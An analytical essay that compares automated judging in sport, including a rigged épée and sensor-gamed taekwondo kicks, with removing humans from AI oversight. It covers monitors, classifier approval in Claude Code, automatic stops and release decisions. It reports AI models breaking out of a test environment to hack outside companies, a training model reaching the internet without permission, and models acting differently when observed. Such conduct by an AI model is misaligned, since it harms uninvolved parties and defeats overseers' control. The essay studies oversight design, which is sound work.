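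Constant agreement with a machine does not show that a person is checking its decisions. An umpire who has accepted a thousand calls in a row may be working with an excellent machine, or may have stopped paying attention. A league could find out by occasionally sending an obviously wrong call to the umpire's earpiece in a practice game.

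## Whether competitors can exploit an automated judge

Competitors change what they do once they learn how a machine decides, just as umpires changed their calls once a machine could correct them. Some tamper with the equipment so that it records something that never happened. Others score points by really triggering the sensor, but without doing what the rule-makers meant to reward. Competitors may also adapt legitimately, by doing more of what the rule has always rewarded now that it is applied consistently.

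Tampering with a sensor is plainly cheating. It is harder to tell whether competitors who change their behavior to satisfy the sensor are exploiting it or adapting legitimately, because that depends on what the rule-makers wanted, which they may never have written down.

### Onishchenko's épée

Fencing judges struggled to see whether a thin, fast blade had landed, or which of two fencers had hit first, so épée fencing adopted electrical scoring in the 1930s. A hit that presses the tip with about 750 grams of force connects two wires running down the blade, completing a circuit that turns on a light.

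On 19 July 1976, at the Montreal Olympics, Boris Onishchenko of the Soviet Union was fencing in the modern pentathlon, where the first hit wins the bout. The scoring light signalled a hit on Adrian Parker of Britain, who protested that nothing had touched him. The referee, Guido Malacarne, briefly examined the épée and let the hit stand.

Jim Fox, Parker's team-mate, fenced Onishchenko next. Sports Illustrated's *The Curious Case of the Electrified Épée* (2020) reports that the light came on while Onishchenko's blade was pointing at the sky. Malacarne annulled the hit and seized the weapon. He later said the Soviet team had first offered him a different one to inspect.

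Officials first announced that the épée was faulty and deducted a few points. The British team manager, Mike Proudfoot, filed a written protest, and the head of the International Fencing Federation, Charles Debeur, took the weapon apart. He found a metal button under a chamois covering on the grip. Onishchenko could press it with two fingers to complete the circuit. The jury disqualified him for fraud.

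NZPA's *Russian out for cheating* reported at the time that Onishchenko denied the weapon was his. But the grip was left-handed, and everyone else on the Soviet team was right-handed. His disqualification eliminated the Soviet Union from the team event, which Britain won.

The scoring box worked properly throughout, but it registered false hits because the hidden button sent it the same signal as a real one. The épée had also passed an inspection before the competition. Officials caught Onishchenko because people could see the light come on without a hit, and even that was not enough to expose him in Parker's bout. If he had pressed the button only when his point was close to an opponent, officials might never have found it.

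Nobody knows how long Onishchenko had been cheating this way. His team-mate Boris Mosolov told Sports Illustrated that competitors had talked openly about his cheating at that year's Soviet championships. Proudfoot thought Montreal was probably the first time, because Onishchenko used the button so clumsily.

Fencing later banned grips like his, according to Paste's *Olympic Oddities*. But *Epee Modifications* (Higginson, 2022), a notice to British fencers, reported another épée with a hidden switch, inside the guard that protects the hand. Higginson asked referees to check there before matches. The notice also quoted the international rules, which require a referee to confiscate equipment altered to record hits at will and expel the fencer from the event. Inspections and penalties discourage tampering, but it remains possible because every fencer carries part of the scoring circuit into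 the bout.

### Which kicks taekwondo's sensors reward

Taekwondo athletes score mainly by kicking an opponent's head or padded trunk protector. Judges sitting around the mat used to decide which kicks counted, and few people trusted them. Asia Times' *Has technology destroyed taekwondo* (2019) reports that the world federation's secretary general admitted match manipulation in 2002 and that more judging disputes followed at the 2008 Olympics. Juan Moreno, a two-time Olympic medallist, recalled that when the International Olympic Committee asked at a meeting what a point was, the taekwondo side could say only that it was a "trembling shock".

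The federation introduced electronic protectors at its 2009 World Championships. Judges had looked and listened for a clear impact, but the new system registers any kick that hits the scoring area with more than a set force. People still have to choose that force, and *Adequacy of setting standards for kick impact in the Taekwondo electronic scoring* notes that they do so subjectively.

Cho, Eom and Jang (2020), in *Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors*, compared 55 matches at a Korean university championship in 2011, which used ordinary protectors, with 55 at the 2012 world university championship, which used electronic ones. They classified 4,916 kicks from video:

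| Kick | Share of kicks, ordinary | Share of kicks, electronic | Scored, ordinary | Scored, electronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundhouse to the body | 56.5% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 10.7% |
| Double roundhouse to the body | 8.6% | 7.6% | 29.7% | 7.9% |
| Turning or back kick to the body | 13.5% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 7.0% |
| Pushing kick to the body | 11.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Any kick to the head | 10.4% | 19.8% | 26.2% | 12.6% |

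Athletes with electronic protectors used fewer of the difficult turning kicks and more of the simple pushing kicks. But pushing kicks scored less often than any other kind, and less often than they had under human judges. The shift fits the common complaint that athletes had learned to score with jabs, but they may have preferred pushing kicks because these are safe and keep an opponent away, rather than because they exploited the sensor.

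The headgear had no sensors, so human judges awarded the points for head kicks. Athletes may have favored head kicks because body kicks now scored so rarely. That could explain the lighter divisions, where head kicks rose from 6.5% to 33.5% of the total, but not the heavier ones, where they fell from 13.3% to 1.4%. Different athletes competed at the two events, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the equipment.

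Later evidence shows a much larger change. Moenig (2017), in *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation*, counted kicks in four men's finals at the 2007 World Championships, before the sensors, and four in 2015. Front-leg kicks are quicker and safer than back-leg kicks, but usually weaker. The average finalist threw 5.5 front-leg kicks in 2007 and 79 in 2015. The average for back-leg kicks barely changed, from 24.5 to 27, although five of the eight finalists in 2015 threw 18 or fewer.

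Moenig studied only eight athletes a year and also counted kicks in which the leg was not fully extended. Still, every finalist in 2015 threw more than twice as many front-leg kicks as any finalist in 2007. Critics called the new style "chicken fighting", according to The Philippine Star's *At Rio, taekwondo departs from origins as Korean martial art* (2016).

The "monkey kick" is a clearer case of exploiting the sensor. An athlete standing very close to an opponent swings a leg up and taps the protector with the inner edge of the foot. An Iranian athlete used it heavily at the 2015 World Championships. Moenig doubts that human judges would ever have given points for it, but at international events they could not overrule the sensors. In Korea, judges began to penalise the kick and deduct the points.

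Steven Capener, a former competitor who studies taekwondo's history, told Asia Times that the sport had become "pretty much a laughing stock". Others thought critics were romanticising the past. Gary Hall, who ran the British squad, said the Koreans of the 1980s and 1990s had produced spectacular knockouts partly because they were professionals fighting amateurs. Jay Park, a Canadian coach, said the new techniques had helped countries without a strong record to win.

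Everyone the reporter spoke to at a 2019 tournament in Japan agreed that the sensors had made taekwondo fair. Capener could still be right, because a sensor can score both athletes by the same standard while giving points for kicks that nobody wanted to encourage.

### How the federation responded

The federation, now called World Taekwondo, has repeatedly changed the rules to make athletes fight differently. In 2016 it began to penalise athletes who held a leg in the air for more than three seconds to block an attack. It has also raised the number of points for difficult kicks. In 2009 a kick to the trunk earned one point, or two if it was a turning kick, according to *Taekwondo Championships Introduce New Technology, Rules*. By June 2018 those kicks earned two and four points, and a turning kick to the head earned five (*Application of the Polar Coordinate Technique in the Study of Technical-Tactical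 Scoring*).

Since January 2026, a turning kick to the head has been worth six points, twice as much as an ordinary head kick. World Taekwondo's *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations*, which sets out that change, also requires head kicks to land with "a proper level of impact". The stated aim is that only such kicks score, which suggests that light contact was still earning points.

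Judges now make the part of the scoring decision that a force sensor cannot. The sensor registers a kick, and a judge adds the extra points if it was a turning kick. When athletes wear gloves with sensors, a punch scores only if the sensor detects the impact and a judge confirms that the punch was valid.

Coaches have less power to challenge the sensors than before. They can no longer request a video replay of a head kick when the headgear is electronic. Since June 2026 they have been able to request a technical review if they suspect a malfunction, but World Taekwondo penalises their athlete if officials find no fault.

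Another option is to require more force, which would exclude light taps but also reject some good kicks. Athletes already complain that kicks that would score on ordinary protectors do not register on electronic ones, according to *Correlation analysis between biomechanical characteristics of taekwondo double roundhouse kick*. The study also notes that the equipment is expensive and that most athletes practise without it. Teams that can afford it therefore have a better chance to learn what the sensors accept.

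Kim Sei Hyeok, a former Korean national coach, suggested taking the sensors out of the soles of athletes' socks so that pushing kicks would no longer score. Moenig expected such fixes to create new disputes and thought a return to human judging deserved serious discussion. Returning to human judges would stop the monkey kick, but it would also bring back the judging that had led the sport to adopt sensors. There appears to be no published count of kicks that shows whether the higher rewards have brought turning kicks back.

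### How Korean baseball players adjusted

Pitchers in Korea have no sensor to touch, but they can learn where the machine calls strikes that umpires did not. Lee, Han and Ko (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball*, examined 2,515 games from 2021 to early July 2024, the last 408 of them under ABS. Human and machine calls differed most at the edges of the strike zone:

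| Pitch | Called strikes, 2023 (umpires) | Called strikes, 2024 (ABS) |
|---|---|---|
| Just inside the top edge | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Curveball just inside the top edge | 46.5% | 84.6% |
| Just inside the bottom edge | 54.4% | 68.8% |
| Just below the bottom edge | 10.5% | 0.6% |

The researchers used one strike zone, based on a batter of average height, but the real zone changes with each batter, so the ABS figures do not measure the system's accuracy.

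Players appear to have adjusted only partly. Batters swung at about the same share of pitches in every part of the zone as before. With two balls and two strikes, pitchers threw more high four-seam fastballs and more sliders near the sides of the zone, but their use of high curveballs did not change significantly. If players had fully adjusted, pitchers would probably have thrown more high curveballs, and batters would have swung at more high pitches.

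Lee and colleagues conclude that pitchers were exploiting the new zone while batters had not yet adjusted. Their evidence is modest because they studied only half a season under ABS and did not follow individual players. Pitchers might have been throwing more high fastballs for other reasons. After three seasons of ABS, the president of the players' association thought players had largely adapted.

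A pitcher who aims for the top edge is adapting legitimately, because the league has published the zone and a pitch that passes through it is meant to be a strike. Throwing curveballs that barely clip the zone is less clearly legitimate, because they meet a written definition that umpires seldom enforced. The Korean system excludes some of these pitches by requiring a strike to pass through the zone at both the middle and the back of the plate. Catchers could also exploit human umpires by framing pitches, which ABS ended.

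### Why a tennis ball is harder to exploit than a body sensor

An automated judge is safe from exploitation if competitors can affect the measurement only by doing what the rule rewards. Electronic line calling in tennis nearly meets this condition. Players cannot reach the cameras, and even a player who knew exactly how the software worked would have no practical way to make it record a ball inside the line except to hit it there.

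Even in tennis, a player could try to catch the tracking operator off guard with a quick underarm serve. But this would exploit the procedure around the system rather than its measurement of the bounce.

Épée fencing fails the condition because the fencer holds part of the scoring equipment. The measurement itself fits the rule well, since a fencer scores by touching the opponent with the tip. Better inspection and more secure weapons would therefore solve most of the problem.

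Preventing tampering with the protector would not help much in taekwondo. Force and contact are only part of what makes a good kick, so an athlete can score without tampering by using a kick that the federation never wanted to reward. The federation has to measure something closer to a good kick, let a judge decide the rest, or accept that the sport now rewards different techniques.

The condition can also fail when nobody is trying to cheat. Traders' own sales can push an index towards the level that halts trading, as in the magnet effect, and an AI system may change its behaviour in response to its monitor. In each case, the measurement's designers need to know every way of producing the reading and decide which should count. Taekwondo's officials were poorly equipped to do this when they turned to sensors, because they could not define a point more precisely than as a "trembling shock".

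## Whether the record supports removing humans from AI oversight

The argument for removing humans from some AI oversight runs as follows:

1. Removing the last human worked where people had defined the ground truth and could check it, the machine had run beside humans for years, its errors were visible and limited, a fallback existed, and competitors could not shape the judgement.
2. Some AI oversight tasks meet these five conditions.
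3. Removing the last human can therefore work for those tasks too.

Removing humans "worked" if the institution had good reason to expect fewer wrong decisions and could cope with the mistakes that remained. Swimming's touchpads are probably the best example.

The first premise is only roughly true. Stock exchanges kept their automatic halts although nobody could define a correct halt. Korean baseball tried ABS in its minor league for four seasons, but the top league never used it to correct umpires' calls. At Wimbledon, the chair umpire could not see that part of the court had no tracking.

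The conditions are more useful as safeguards than as strict requirements. A checkable ground truth and a long trial let people measure how often a machine is wrong, while visible errors and a fallback let them repair its mistakes. If competitors cannot shape the judgement, the error rate should not rise once they learn how the machine decides. An AI task that lacks one of these safeguards needs another source of the same protection.

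### Objections to the five conditions

Sports leagues could decide by rule what counted as a correct call. A pitch is a strike if it passes through the zone the league has chosen. A company can't make an AI system harmless by defining it as harmless, but it can forbid particular acts, such as deleting a customer database without permission, and have a machine check for them. These rules are useful, but they share the weakness of taekwondo's sensors, because a system could obey every written rule and still do something nobody wanted.

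Long trials are also harder to arrange for AI. A tennis ball bounced much the same way in 2020 as in 2006, so 14 years of challenges at the US Open were good evidence of how well the cameras would work on their own. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a monitor that worked well on one model may miss mistakes made by its replacement.

On the other hand, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or sending messages) act so often that a monitor can build up a large record in weeks. If the monitor makes no serious error in *n* independent decisions, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, or three in a million after a million decisions. But this assumes that future decisions resemble past ones. Tennis has a similar problem with court surfaces, so it requires separate tests for clay. Before relying on the monitor with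 a new model, AI companies could similarly run it beside human reviewers again.

The condition that errors be visible and limited faces a more serious objection. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A wrong line call takes a point from one player, and an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. The hacked companies, however, had not agreed to take part in the test, and nobody can undo a leak of private data.

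Most of what agents do is much less dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built. It estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions, and some of the riskiest were probably tests. The figure supports automating the approval of reversible actions, but not of irreversible ones.

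A human fallback works only if people can still do the job, and baseball umpires became less accurate after a season of repeating the machine's calls. AI has an advantage over sport here because a computer job can usually wait until someone works out what went wrong, whereas a tennis match has to continue with somebody calling the lines.

The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet. AI models can behave differently when they are observed, whereas a tennis ball cannot react to a camera. Their written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the concern at Anthropic that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its text. A monitor that reads only the text would then catch fewer problems. This objection is weaker when the monitor can judge the finished work without relying on the model's account of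 what it was doing.

### Three oversight tasks compared

The conditions give very different results for three tasks that people now do or share with machines:

| Condition | Accepting a verified proof | Approving an agent's routine actions | Releasing a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth defined and checkable | Yes, once people agree on the statement | For some actions | No |
| Years of use beside humans | Yes | Months | No |
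| Errors visible and limited | Mostly | Usually limited, not always visible | Possibly neither |
| Fallback | Expert review, or waiting | Stopping, or asking the user | Delaying the release |
| The judged party cannot shape the judgement | Nearly, if people fix the statement first | Partly | No |

### Accepting a proof that a machine has checked

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone must first write the proof in a formal language that leaves no gaps. The core of a good checker is small enough for experts to examine closely, and mathematicians can run the same proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

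Human referees have sometimes needed this help. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not fully check the computer calculations it relied on. Hales then led a project to write a formal version, which proof checkers verified in 2014.

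A proof checker cannot establish whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the checker will correctly accept a disproof of the wrong statement. A tennis operator who selects the wrong service box makes a similar mistake.

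A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If an AI system is going to write the proof, people should fix the statement beforehand so that the system cannot substitute an easier one. After that, a human who approved the proof line by line would add little. A mistake would also be easier to correct than a wrong line call, because the whole proof remains available for anyone to recheck.

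Some mathematicians would object that a proof nobody understands has limited value. That is a good reason for people to study the proof, but they can study it without the power to overrule the checker.

### Approving an agent's routine actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate automated classifier allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change with unusually detailed figures on how people review an agent's requests.

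Users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can disagree with it about what they want done, which they know better than it does.

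Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.) The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. From the published totals, the results break down like this:

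| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier could each have vetoed a command, together they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), just 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so they helped least where a second check mattered most. The 5% is imprecise because it is based on only six caught commands.

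Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. Gomes and McPeak, who make a competing product, likewise write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no project to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often get more done. The announcement does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, so it is unclear how much of its success came from blocking commands too readily.

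Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

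Auto mode should also be compared with what users actually do, rather than with careful human review. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off altogether. For many of these users, the classifier added a check where there had been none.

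### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

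Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That would resemble the change in football, where officials let play continue and correct mistakes afterwards. But the study compared people with different amounts of experience, and users who distrusted the agent may have quit long before their 750th session.

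In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical information or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help. These users were mostly managing the work, which is useful but doesn't show that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

Some form of human involvement was also less common on complex tasks, accompanying 67% of actions on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every step takes longer when a task has more steps, so people tend to stop doing it on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to make mistakes.

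These findings make a good case for removing human oversight of routine, reversible actions within the user's own workspace, but they do not justify removing it everywhere. Under auto mode's rules, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The program falls back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude cannot make progress. That user will be less tired of permission requests than someone who has already answered 50, but may not have followed what Claude was doing for the past hour.

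### Deciding whether a new model is safe to release

No agreed test exists for whether a new model is safe enough. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its training, while Anthropic argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held and pointed to its own 186-page risk report. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the difference as a public gap between the two rivals. The companies had similar technology and had looked at similar risks, but they had no equivalent of tennis's high-speed film to show which was right.

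Companies are trying to improve on this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings complications that developers did not foresee.

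The leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a letter to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

Past releases provide little data on the risk of disaster. Suppose a company has released ten models without a disaster, and each release carried the same independent risk. At the 95% confidence level used above, that risk could still be as high as 26% per release, because even then the chance of ten safe releases in a row would be about 5% (0.74^10). The true risk may be far lower, but ten safe releases are too few to show that.

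Human judgement also has problems in AI oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A human still makes the final decision, but works for a company that stands to gain from the release, as if a tennis player's own team had appointed the umpire.

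That is an argument for outside review rather than automation. A machine could run the tests and compare the scores with limits the company set in advance, but it would have no better way than the company's leaders to decide whether the tests covered the dangers that matter.

### Whether trading halts support automatic stops

Exchanges can accept a crude trigger for trading halts because they use it only to stop trading, never to certify that a market is healthy. By the same reasoning, AI developers can automate decisions to stop while people still decide what to approve.

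OpenAI has begun to do this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes how the company handles models from training to public use. An incident in September shows why it wanted faster stops. A research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a monitor detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

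OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models' output also stops if the system itself fails. This is a much safer design than Wimbledon's in 2025, where play continued without full tracking.

But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If most of the delay in September came from deciding what to do, a faster switch would not have removed it. OpenAI has automated this decision for one event. When its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now stops the job and alerts the security staff. A machine can check for this event, as it can for a 7% fall in the S&P 500, without judging how serious the situation is.

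Automatic stops also make good use of imperfect monitors. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that misses a third of dangerous actions could still be worth using to trigger stops, provided that false alarms are not too frequent and other safeguards remain. If a company instead treated the absence of an alarm as approval, that third would go ahead without human review.

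Companies have made broader promises to stop development, but these work less like circuit breakers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable protections are ready. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

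Someone at the company has to decide whether a model has reached that level. After the July break-out, outside experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own line, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Nobody argues this way about whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%. The framework's specific promises are also voluntary, although EU law now requires developers of the most advanced models to have such a policy.

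Turning these promises into automatic rules would create problems that exchanges have already faced. A company that expects a high test score to halt its work has a reason to test less thoroughly, much as traders may sell early when a halt is near. METR's list accordingly includes commitments not to underestimate what a model can do. If stops came too often, companies would probably raise the threshold for them, as US regulators did after the needless halts of 1997.

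Stopping an AI system can also do harm. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable, whereas halting an experiment loses only a few hours of computing. The case for automatic stops is therefore strongest during training and testing, before other people depend on the system.

The comparison with stock exchanges does not hold for restarts. A market can reopen on a timer because traders then find new prices themselves, but no similar process makes an AI system safe while it is switched off. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added further barriers. Restarting a system after a safety stop means approving it, and people should make that decision.

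### What the law and the UK government ask of humans

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

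The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 rules out high-risk systems that nobody can override or stop. It does not generally require a person to approve every output, and it does not govern a proof checker or a typical coding agent. Electronic line calling would fail Article 14's test on an ordinary "out" call. The lack of an override is tolerable when a point is at stake, but it would be much harder to defend if a machine had refused someone a loan.

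The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more sweeping demand on 30 November 2026, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

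This guardrail also leaves room for automation. A user who lets a classifier approve file edits keeps control if they can see what the agent has done and stop it. The guardrail requires both, and a stop button provides only the second. If monitors become less able to detect misbehaviour, people could keep every formal power to intervene without knowing when to use it.

### False comfort and legitimate authority

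Critics of nominal oversight have the stronger argument about routine approvals. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security specialists, takes Anthropic's approval figures as evidence that the "human-in-the-loop" is not working as designed. A company that counts a tired user's click as a safeguard may spend less on measures that would help, such as limiting which files an agent can reach.

However, the poor performance of one kind of human check does not show that every kind is useless. The testers who missed dangerous commands had a few seconds for each one and no special reason to be suspicious. An engineer who has an hour to review a single major change, and the authority to refuse it, has a different job. Companies could test that engineer with planted errors, as a league could test its umpires.

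Another argument for keeping a human is accountability. On this view, people who bear the consequences of a decision are entitled to an answer from someone who could have decided otherwise and who can lose their position over it. A machine cannot provide that, even if it makes fewer errors.

The record suggests that accountability does not require a person to be involved in every decision. No one at Wimbledon makes the "out" calls, but the club's chief executive still had to explain why some were missing. American regulators answer for the thresholds at which trading stops, even though no official orders a particular halt. Similarly, a company can be responsible for the classifier it chose and for the actions it set the classifier to allow.

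This reply is weaker when applied to the release of a powerful model. Tennis players enter tournaments voluntarily and know that the machine's call will be final, but most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have not agreed to the risk and may not be the company's customers. Burnham argued that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", whereas the executives who approve OpenAI's releases answer to the company's board.

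If legitimacy is the reason for keeping a human, then that human should answer to the people at risk. A public regulator with the power to block a release might meet this condition, but a company's own sign-off does not. The regulator would also need independent tests and enough time to study the results. An official who received a 186-page risk report the evening before a launch would have the authority to block it but little chance of working out whether they should.
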